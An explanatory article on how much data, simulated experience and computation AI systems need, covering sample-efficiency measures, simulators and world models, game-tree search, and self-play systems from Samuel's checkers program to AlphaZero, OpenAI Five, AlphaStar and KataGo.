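# How much training data and simulated experience AI systems need, and how efficiency changes it

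## How data and experience are counted

Most AI systems today learn their abilities from examples or practice. To do a task well, some programs need the equivalent of decades of practice and others need a few hours. Researchers call a system more sample-efficient, or data-efficient, when it needs fewer examples or less practice to learn a task. This efficiency matters most where each sample is expensive, as with robots or particle accelerators, and much less where a computer can generate billions of samples. Much of the disagreement about how efficient AI systems are, and how they compare with people, comes from using the same name for different quantities.

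### Training, use and compute

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. For each example, the model produces an output, and a procedure calculates the error and which direction to move each parameter to reduce it. The procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats with the next example. A language model's examples are stretches of text, measured in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For most of training, the task is to predict the next token.

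Some tasks have no right answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The reward can be very sparse, as in chess, where it can be a single point for a win at the end of the game.

Using a trained system is separate from training it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from an input by applying what it learned in training. The parameters normally do not change during inference, so a chatbot that reads a document today retains nothing from it in tomorrow's conversation unless someone stores the text or trains the chatbot on it.

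Both activities take calculation, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to that research group's database of models, gives a rule of thumb. Running a network once on one example takes about 2 FLOP per connection. Training on the example takes about three times that, because working out the corrections costs twice as much as producing the output. For language models this gives

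$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{passes over the data}$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on a single pass through 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer afterwards takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, sixty million times less. Training on the same text twice doubles the compute but adds no new data, so the number of tokens processed can be many times the number of unique tokens.

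### Four sources of experience

Recorded human data is the most familiar source, and includes text, labelled photographs, the moves of chess masters and logs of people driving. Its amount is fixed until somebody records more. Reinforcement learning can also use recorded data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the offline setting, where the system learns from a static log of past samples and cannot try actions itself.

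Experience is hardest to collect in the real world, where each attempt to grip an object with a robot or adjust a particle accelerator with a control program takes time and may break something. Reinforcement learning can take millions of such interactions, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes as acceptable in simulation but prohibitive on a real machine, where every step uses scarce beam time. Learning to drive by trial and error also takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026).

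Simulators are programs that reproduce the rules of a game or the behaviour of a real setting, which makes trials cheap and fast. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving program on 20 billion simulated steps. At ten steps per second of driving, that is about 63 years of experience, and the training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. In earlier work, two of the same researchers had used a simulator that ran at 2,000 steps a second, which would need nearly four months to produce 20 billion steps. The supply of simulated experience depended on chips and the speed of the code rather than on human drivers, so anyone who wanted ten times as much could have paid for ten times the computation. In this sense, a simulator turns a data problem into a compute problem. The price can be very low. *Measuring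 Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites a rate of 25 dollars for a billion frames of one simulated 3D environment.

The exchange doesn't always work so well, partly because some simulators are slow. A full accelerator simulation may take seconds per step, and a detailed simulation of a particle detector takes hours. At one hour a step, a million steps would occupy a computer for 114 years. A simulator also supplies only what its makers put into it. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained their program purely by self-play (practice against copies of itself). Its 63 years of simulated practice included no human drivers, so it didn't learn how people drive. It drove fast and cut in, and in tests against replayed human traffic it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving brought that down to about 0.7%. These tests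 also took place in simulation, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to real roads.

The remaining source is imagined experience. The system learns a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and practises inside it. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) built a program called SimPLe that learned old video games this way. It played the game, trained a network to predict the next screen and reward, practised inside that network, then returned to the game with its improved play, repeating the cycle 15 times. During training it made 102,400 moves in the actual game and 15.2 million in the imagined one, roughly 150 imagined moves for every real one. Prediction errors accumulate over a run, so the practice runs were short, typically 50 steps, and each began from a recorded moment of actual play. The textbook *Learning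 to Play* (2026) states that, generally, learning from a model saves samples provided that the model predicts well.

The difference from a simulator lies in where the rules come from. Programmers write them into a simulator, whereas a world model has to extract them from samples, and those samples must come from somewhere. (In SimPLe's case the "real" game was itself an emulator running on a computer. "Real" in this literature often means only "outside the world model".)

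### A ratio with four blanks

A sample is one unit of what a system learns from, such as a labelled image, a game, a frame or a token. Dorner defines sample efficiency as

$$\text{sample efficiency}(\text{task, score, algorithm}) = \frac{1}{\text{samples the algorithm needs for that score on that task}}$$

A program that reaches a target score after one million frames is twice as sample-efficient as one that needs two million. Dorner compares the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score because scores reached with a fixed number of samples are harder to interpret. Twice the points in a video game does not necessarily mean playing twice as well, but needing twice the samples for the same score does mean half the efficiency. Theorists use a stricter measure, sample complexity, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* defines as the smallest number of samples that guarantees,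 with high probability, an error below a set threshold. Dorner's measure describes actual training runs and does not guarantee the result of a future run.

The formula gives a number only after someone specifies the task, the score, the unit and what the learner knew at the start. Changing the task alone can change that number severalfold. On the game Freeway, SimPLe needed less than a tenth as many samples as a tuned version of Rainbow, a standard method that learns without a world model. On more than half of the games it needed at most half as many, and on some it had no advantage.

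Changing the target score can reverse a ranking of methods by sample efficiency, because a method that learns the basics quickly may then stall, and it has no sample-efficiency figure for scores it never reaches. *RL-IF* (2026) therefore measures sample efficiency at 90%, 95% and 100% of a standard method's best result, and reports both the average and the figure for 100%.

The learner's prior, or starting knowledge, is the condition that comparisons most often omit. A control program for one accelerator beamline can begin from a network trained on a related beamline or in a cruder simulator. It then needs fewer new interactions, but the earlier training also used samples. Samples used during development can also go uncounted. Dorner gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Rerunning its final design took less than a third as long as the original training,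 during which engineers kept changing the network. A count of the final run alone leaves out the earlier training that informed the design.

A single efficiency ratio can depend on several choices about what to count. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) tested language-model agents on 749 programming tasks. One method let the model learn from its own attempts held in its working text, then trained those lessons into its parameters. It solved 51.4% of the tasks on average, against 17.7% for a standard reinforcement learning method, with 9.6 times fewer "environment samples". This count excludes the text the model was trained on beforehand and any further training on attempts already collected. The count for the standard method also covers its complete run, even if its best score came early. Because the two methods ended at different scores, 9.6 is not a ratio of sample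 efficiencies in Dorner's sense. The advantage may well be real and large, but it applies only to the number of new attempts used by a model that had already learned a great deal.

### Units and conversions

Data has no common unit, unlike compute. The guide *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* counts images for image recognition, words for language models, and timesteps for reinforcement learning, which has no dataset in the ordinary sense. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) follows the same practice and warns that direct comparisons hold only within a field.

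The choice of unit can mislead even within one field. Early experiments on Atari video games, for many years the main test bed for reinforcement learning, gave every program the same number of episodes, or complete games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that better players last longer in many games. A program that learned early therefore got more data than its rivals, which could magnify its lead. They recommend counting frames, the individual screen images a game produces.

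Most programs choose an action only once every four frames and repeat it in between, so one step, or decision, spans four frames. It can be hard to tell whether a published count refers to frames or steps, as *Go-Explore* (2019) notes, and the two usually differ by a factor of four. With the game running at 60 frames a second, the common amounts convert as follows.

| Amount | Working | Equivalent time |
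|---|---|---|
| 200 million Atari frames | 200,000,000 ÷ 60 | 926 hours, or 38.6 days |
| 100,000 Atari steps of 4 frames | 400,000 ÷ 60 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| 20 billion driving steps | 20,000,000,000 ÷ 10 | 63 years |

The two Atari rows are the standard budgets in that research, and *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) gives the ratio between them as 500. Comparing 200 million with 100,000 directly would give 2,000, because one is a count of frames and the other of steps. (Dorner's text has 38.6 hours for 200 million frames, a slip for days.)

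One token of English text is about three quarters of a word, so the 499 billion tokens in the training dataset for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, are about 374 billion words. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* treats such conversions as order-of-magnitude guesses.

Units such as timesteps don't measure how much a system learns from a sample. An hour of driving on an empty motorway contains the same number of timesteps as an hour at a crowded junction. This guide counts timesteps rather than information gained because published papers report timesteps.

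### Samples against calculation

Compute efficiency measures how little calculation a system needs to reach a stated score, whatever the amount of data. It can fall when sample efficiency rises, and vice versa. Suppose two methods teach a robot arm to sort parcels equally well, but method B needs a tenth as many attempts as method A and ten times as much calculation. Assume that 10¹⁹ FLOP cost 20 dollars, a real attempt costs 10 cents, and a simulated attempt costs a thousandth of a cent.

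| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Training calculation | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Total cost with real attempts | $10,020 | $1,200 |
| Total cost with simulated attempts | $21 | about $200 |

Method B is ten times as sample-efficient as method A but only a tenth as compute-efficient, so it is the obvious choice on real hardware but a poor one in the simulator.

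SimPLe is a real example of this. In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) made the older Rainbow method update its network far more often for each step of play. After 100,000 steps, the retuned version was about level with SimPLe, and Kaiser and colleagues accept that each does better on 13 of the 26 games. SimPLe's practice phase used almost four times as many network updates, not counting the training of its world model, and a full run took more than three weeks. Much of the apparent benefit of simulated experience therefore came from making more updates per sample, which an older method could also do with less computation. Published comparisons increasingly report running time as well as sample counts. In *RL-IF*, one method needs fewer samples than its rival in all six test environments but less running time in only five.

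### Whether self-generated data count

Programs that learn a board game entirely by self-play, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, start from the rules and use no human games, but they play millions of games against themselves. Their sample efficiency under Dorner's formula depends on which data are counted. It is infinite if only outside data count, because the number of samples is then zero, and tiny if every self-play game counts.

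Which count to use depends on the purpose. The number of games matters to whoever pays for the training, because each game takes computation, while the amount of outside data matters to anyone who wants to apply the method in a field with no expert records. Needing no outside data doesn't help with a physical robot that lacks a good simulator, since each self-generated trial would have to happen on hardware.

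The figure of zero also slightly understates what the system starts with. A chess simulator gives the exact result of any legal move, which is a great deal of starting knowledge, and no robot has the equivalent. In the driving experiment, the "30 minutes of human data" covers only the demonstrations. The simulated scenes took their road layouts, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, even in the version with no demonstrations.

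The question of how to count data and experience now extends well beyond games. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk by Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, about a shift from systems that learn solely from human data to systems that learn from their own interactions. The gap between the data count and the experience count widens as a system generates more of its own experience.

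Comparisons between AI systems and people usually mix different kinds of experience. A chess player's experience is normally reported as the number of games she has played, which leaves out the positions she worked through in her head. Comparing that number with all of a program's self-play games includes the program's simulated experience but not the player's.

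## Programs that search instead of learning

Chess programs work through possible positions before they move, and for decades they did little else. Those earlier programs needed almost no training data because a programmer wrote in the rules, and the computer used them to calculate where each move could lead.

### Looking ahead

No computer can calculate chess to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves. One move by each side therefore leads to roughly 1,000 positions, and a 40-move game to about 10¹²⁰ variations. A computer checking a million variations a second would take more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating which side is ahead. His sample formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It took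 off half a point for each weakness in the pawns, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted Black's total from White's.

A program has to work backwards from the end positions, assuming that each side picks the move that suits it best. This procedure is called minimax. It is necessary because the program could reach the highest-scoring position it finds only if the opponent cooperated. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, with scores given from White's point of view.

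| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −2, +6, +4 | −2 |
| C | 0, +7, +8 | 0 |

Black would answer each move with the lowest-scoring reply, so White should play A and expect +1. Move B could lead to +6, but only if Black plays badly.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of +1. It then scores the first reply to B, which is −2. Black can therefore hold White to −2 or less after B, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. The first reply to C, at 0, rules out C in the same way. The program has scored five positions instead of nine. How many it can skip depends on the order in which it scores them. If it had started with C and left Black's best reply to B and C until last,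 it would have scored all nine.

With *n* moves in every position and a look-ahead of *d* moves (counting each side's moves separately), the full tree has *n*ᵈ end positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs to score only

$$n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

of them, which is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 in the example. Arthur Samuel, who spent years on a program that played checkers, gave a larger case. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress* (1967), calculated that with 8 moves per position and a look-ahead of 10, the number falls from about a billion to 66,000. On his computer that meant 5 minutes instead of more than 1,000 hours. Actual ordering is never perfect, but he still put the saving in real games at a factor of a thousand or more.

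Stopping the search at a fixed depth can give a misleading score when pieces are being exchanged. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula counts White as a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted to score only quiet positions, where no such exchange is under way. Samuel's program normally looked at least three moves ahead and continued to a maximum of 20 while captures were pending.

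### Where the human knowledge went

The rules generate the tree, but people had to supply the scoring formula, at least in outline. In his earlier paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel tested two ways for a program to improve on what he had given it.

One way Samuel's checkers program learned was by storing positions with the scores that looking ahead had produced. If a three-move look-ahead later ended at a stored position, that position's score already included three further moves, so the program reused its earlier search and in effect saw six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played at the level of a better-than-average novice, with good openings and a weak middle game. Samuel estimated that a significantly better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

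The other way was to adjust the scoring formula. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for the position with the score that look-ahead now gave, and changed the weights to bring the two closer. It did this while playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during a game. After 28 games, it was approaching what Samuel's testers called a better-than-average player. The games averaged 68 moves, about 20 of which changed the formula, so the program reached that level after about 560 corrections.

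That is a tiny amount of experience, and it was enough mostly because of the program's prior. Samuel had supplied 38 candidate features, such as mobility and control of the centre, and the program had only to choose 16 and weight them. He had also fixed the rule that having more pieces is good, and he noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have learned to lose its pieces as skilfully as possible. The hand-made list also limited what the program could learn. Samuel could not define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, and he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent features of its own.

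By 1967 Samuel had added about 250,000 positions from recorded master games. The program learned from these much faster than from play. It could process 300 to 600 moves a minute instead of about one, because it only had to compare its preferred move with the master's and needed hardly any look-ahead. In 1965 it still lost all four of its games by mail to the world champion, though it drew one hurried game played in person.

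IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched more than 100 million positions a second, compared with about 700,000 for its predecessor, Deep Thought. Its scoring function had roughly 8,000 features, and its engineers set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Beyond the book, Deep Blue used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had favoured. It therefore used a good deal of human data, but mostly for the opening, and after that it relied on search and the scoring function its engineers had written.

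### Scoring positions by random play

For the board game Go, nobody managed to write a scoring formula that worked nearly as well. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, instead had a program judge each position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game many times and averaging the results. The rules alone determine who won each playout, so the method needs no expert advice or training data.

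It does need a lot of playouts. The error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so estimating a winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000, as Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, pointed out. Spending that many on every move would waste most of them on bad ones. The program therefore gives the next playout to the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{W_i}{N_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

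Here *W* is the number of playouts won after move *i*, *N* the number tried, *t* the number tried across all moves, and *c* a constant that sets how much to explore. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well, and the right-hand term favours moves with few trials. Suppose three moves have won 4 of 9, 2 of 6 and 14 of 15 playouts. With *c* = 1 and natural logarithms, their values are 1.06, 1.09 and 1.41, so the next playout goes to the third move. If that move kept losing, its value would fall and the search would try the others again.

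Monte Carlo tree search applies this choice at every position in a growing tree. Each round follows the highest values to the edge of the tree, adds a position, plays a random game from it, and updates the record of every position on that path. Good moves get a growing share of the random games, so the tree becomes deepest where play is strongest. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the gold medal for Go on a small 9×9 board at the 11th Computer Olympiad. AlphaZero later kept the tree but replaced the random games with a trained network's evaluations.

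### Exchanging search for training

Search and learning can partly replace each other, and Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one is needed to replace a given amount of the other. He used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots. During training, each network searched 64 positions per move. For the comparison, he took snapshots from the 9×9 board and let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move.

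For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute at play time. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position and the program plays the network's first choice of move. Whether more training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will be used. A tenfold increase adds nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen fifteenths of the compute used in play. At Jones's rate, it therefore reduces total compute once play would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times the original training compute.

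Jones had expected compute at play time to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised at how easily one replaced the other. He explained that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all the positions it might meet. His result is about compute, and ten times the training compute doesn't mean ten times the games, because he made networks deeper or wider as well as training them for longer. The exchange rate of 15 to 10 also comes from one small game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites evidence that strength grows similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but not the same exchange rate.

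In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a program play chess without any search. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, with about 530 million different positions. They had Stockfish, a leading search program, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, the network scores every legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

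The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The system still used search in overwhelmingly won positions, where the team let Stockfish choose the move because the network sometimes wandered between winning plans.

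They also ran a tournament among programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on the same method.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not tested | 2711 |

Search added more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela, and the new network was still about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had scored its training data. A 400-point lead corresponds to roughly ten wins for every loss. Training had moved much of the search from play time to the 24 years of processor time spent scoring the data, but it hadn't made search unnecessary.

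### Stockfish today

Stockfish has moved towards learning. In 2020 its developers introduced a small neural network to score positions in place of hand-designed rules. The network takes little computation to run because a move changes only a few pieces, so most of the previous calculation can be reused. This matters in a program that can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to Stockfish's 2026 announcement of version 18.

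Stockfish's training data has grown greatly. Version 14, from 2021, used billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish's own engine. Version 18 used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data. For version 19, the newest release, the Stockfish team reports hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. If that means at least 200 billion, it is several hundred times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used. Version 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18, but the network's design and training method also changed, so it is unclear how much the extra data helped.

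The developers also use games to test proposed changes to the code. According to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, these tests had used over 10 billion games and more than 20,200 years of processor time by June 2026. Counts of training positions leave out these games, although they shaped the program. Stockfish, the strongest descendant of the programs that needed almost no data, therefore now depends on a vast amount of it, nearly all produced by other programs.

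### Why search stayed mostly in games

Shannon hoped that chess would lead to machines that could translate languages, route telephone calls and orchestrate melodies, and he thought many of them were possible in the near future. He chose chess because its allowed moves and goal are sharply defined. Samuel looked for the same qualities in checkers, but warned that many economically important problems have no definite, known rules.

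Search requires the exact result of each action, and no rulebook gives the position of a towel after a robot pulls one corner. Each step must also be fast to compute, which rules out simulators as slow as those for particle detectors. Finally, search requires a way to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In Go, random playouts can replace a scoring formula only because every game ends with a winner. Translation has no such result, and people can disagree about which of two translations is better.

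Some practical problems meet these conditions. Samuel noted that alpha-beta is a special case of branch and bound, a method that researchers were already using to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In that problem, the distances are known, adding up a route's length takes very little computation, and a shorter route is better.

If a program isn't given the rules, it has to learn them from samples before it can search. Samuel thought this was possible in principle, but that it was a complication best left until later. Programs such as SimPLe eventually did it, and others search using the models they have learned.

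## Self-play and the number of games it takes

Since Samuel's checkers program, self-play has produced programs that match or beat the best human players at backgammon, Go, chess and some video games, usually after millions of games.

### How self-play works

A network starts with random parameters and chooses the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine who won, and the program stores the positions, the moves and the result. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the network more likely to choose moves that led to wins, or better at predicting results. The updated network plays both sides of the next games, and the cycle repeats.

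In self-play, both sides improve together, so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. *Learning to Play* describes this as a natural curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game, so she couldn't learn from the results which of her ideas were better than others.

Programs differ in when the new copy takes over. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win 55% of its test games against the current best one to replace it. AlphaZero, the more general program that followed, had no such test and always played with the latest parameters.

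### Why it takes so many games

Each self-play game gives a program one result, a win or a loss, which contains at most one bit of information. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that this result is also noisy, since a player can lose a good position through a later mistake. Averaging reduces the noise slowly, as it does with Coulom's random playouts. A program needs around 10,000 games to detect that a change in play has raised its winning rate from 50% to 51%.

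A program learning from self-play also has to work out which of a game's many moves deserve credit for the result. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical game at 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go and about 20,000 decisions in Dota 2. One remedy is temporal difference learning, which corrects each prediction towards the next, much as Samuel's program adjusted its scores. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning in one position and 45% in the next, training lowers the first estimate and also corrects earlier ones, by less the further back they are. The network therefore gets a correction at every move, but these corrections help little at first because only the final results connect the predictions to who actually wins.

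Finally, old games become less useful because the opponent keeps changing. In small experiments on early training, Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently. Training on samples only a few minutes old also slowed learning considerably. At least with that training method, developers therefore can't make up for playing fewer games by training longer on each one.

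A program that trains only against its latest copy can also cycle through strategies without improving. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the program may learn all three in turn and forget each one. To avoid this, OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, played 20% of its games against older versions of itself.

### From backgammon to Go

Self-play's first big success after Samuel's checkers program was in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes networks that began with random play and no advice about strategy. Their first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After a few thousand games, they had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000, the best network played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

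Tesauro added the hand-designed features he had built for Neurogammon to the versions of TD-Gammon that played world-class opponents. One of these versions lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by a single point. According to MIT's lecture slides *TD-Gammon*, it had trained on 1.5 million games.

Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. The dice create varied positions even when both players have the same habits, and they help random play eventually end. Without dice, a program can settle into a narrow set of positions and develop a bad strategy that works only against itself. Tesauro expected that programs for games such as chess would need added randomness, and AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities during training.

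DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games before it played against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides its training into three stages: a network learned to imitate human moves, self-play improved that network, and the resulting games trained another network to predict who would win. The AlphaGo team used about 30 million positions from human games for the imitation stage. For the prediction stage, they generated about 30 million games and kept only one position from each. Positions from the same game share a result, and when the team had trained on whole games, the network memorized the results instead of learning to evaluate positions.

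AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to WGBH's *computer learns to play go at superhuman levels without human knowledge* (2017). DeepMind (2017) reported that it then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A longer run lasted 40 days and took 29 million games, according to generationux's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a web summary of the research paper.

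AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For each of the three, 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, generated the games and 64 newer ones trained the network. In a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

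AlphaZero, the more general method, seems to have been less sample-efficient in Go than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero used the board's symmetry to turn each position into eight training examples, which AlphaZero did not do because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol after 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or about 5 million games if it played them at an even rate. Discover reports that AlphaGo Zero could beat that version after 36 hours. Assuming an even rate again, that is about 2.5 million games. The two systems differed in other details too, so symmetry may explain only part of the gap.

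### Video games and simulated years

For video games, researchers usually report playing time instead of the number of games. OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, trained for 180 days spread over ten months. It learned from about 2 million steps every 2 seconds, and each step covers 0.133 seconds of play, so one second of training contained about 37 hours of Dota, and 180 days contained about 66,000 years. This calculation is rough because the rate is rounded and the batch size varied. Berner and colleagues write "frames" in their summary but measure their batches in steps. If they meant the game's own frames, the total would be a quarter as large. OpenAI gave a figure of 45,000 years when it announced the victory, equivalent to about 530 million games of 45 minutes.

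Some of that total went to development. OpenAI later trained the final design again with about a fifth of the compute, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the old one.

The figures for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, are harder to compare because they come from two training runs. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a 14-day run in which each agent, or separately trained player, experienced up to 200 years of play. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said in a public question session that 200 years of play was about 10 million games.

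A later run of 44 days produced the version that ranked above 99.8% of human players. PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers* attaches the 200-year figure to this run, but the technical details imply much more. According to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent and used each piece of experience twice, which leaves 25,000 new steps. The average gap between steps was 0.37 seconds, so

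$$25{,}000 \times 0.37\ \text{seconds} \times 44\ \text{days of training} \approx 1{,}100\ \text{years of play per agent}$$

At ten minutes a game, that is about 59 million games per agent. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once in a "league", where they played against each other and against saved copies. The whole league therefore had about 13,000 years of experience, or 700 million games.

The league eventually contained almost 900 players, but nearly all of them were saved copies of the 12 agents at different stages, and a saved copy doesn't train any further. Multiplying 1,100 years by 900, to get about a million years, would therefore count the same experience many times. Multiplying the 200 years of the earlier run by its 600 or so players, to get 120,000 years, would be wrong for the same reason.

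| Program | Human games used in training | Games against itself |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | None | 1.5 million |
| AlphaGo | About 30 million positions | More than 30 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | None | 4.9 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 29 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | 44 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | 24 million |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | 21 million |
| OpenAI Five | None | About 530 million |
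| AlphaStar, 44 days | 971,000 games | About 59 million per agent |

### How AlphaZero gets more from each game

AlphaZero relies on more than the result of a game. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The program then runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search from that position.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the opponent has a strong reply to A, and it visits the three moves 200, 560 and 40 times. The shares of these visits, 25%, 70% and 5%, become the training target for the move probabilities at that position. These shares are usually better than the network's own probabilities because the search looks further ahead, so training on them improves the network. The next search starts from the improved network and can look even further ahead.

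Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimizes

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the actual result, *v* the predicted result, *π* the search's share of visits for each move and *p* the network's probability for it. In the example, the right-hand part starts at 1.09 and would fall to 0.75, its minimum, if the network matched the search exactly.

The network learns from a target that the search supplies for every move, as well as from the single number that records the game's result. Picking one move out of 35, a typical number of legal moves in chess, can convey up to about 5 bits, so the search could provide as many as 400 bits over a game of 80 moves. The real amount is much smaller because the network already predicts most of what the search will prefer. Still, each correction applies to a specific move in a known position, so there is no need to work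 out afterwards which move was responsible for the result.

AlphaZero gets this extra information through calculation. At 800 simulations a move, an 80-move game takes 64,000 simulations, and 44 million games take almost 3 trillion. DeepMind used 5,000 chips for 9 hours, which works out to less than 4 seconds of one chip's time per game.

### Where KataGo's saving came from

Wu's Go program, KataGo, shows how inefficient the early versions of this method were. Wu compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, or 1.4 processor-years, about one-fiftieth as much processor time.

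To find out how much each change saved, Wu repeated the first two days of training, removing one change at a time. The factors below show how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each change.

| Change | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches deeply on a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the wasted visits from the training target | 1.25 |
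| Global pooling | Lets every part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will hold each point on the board, and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones are close to capture, and speeds up the end of the game | 1.55 |

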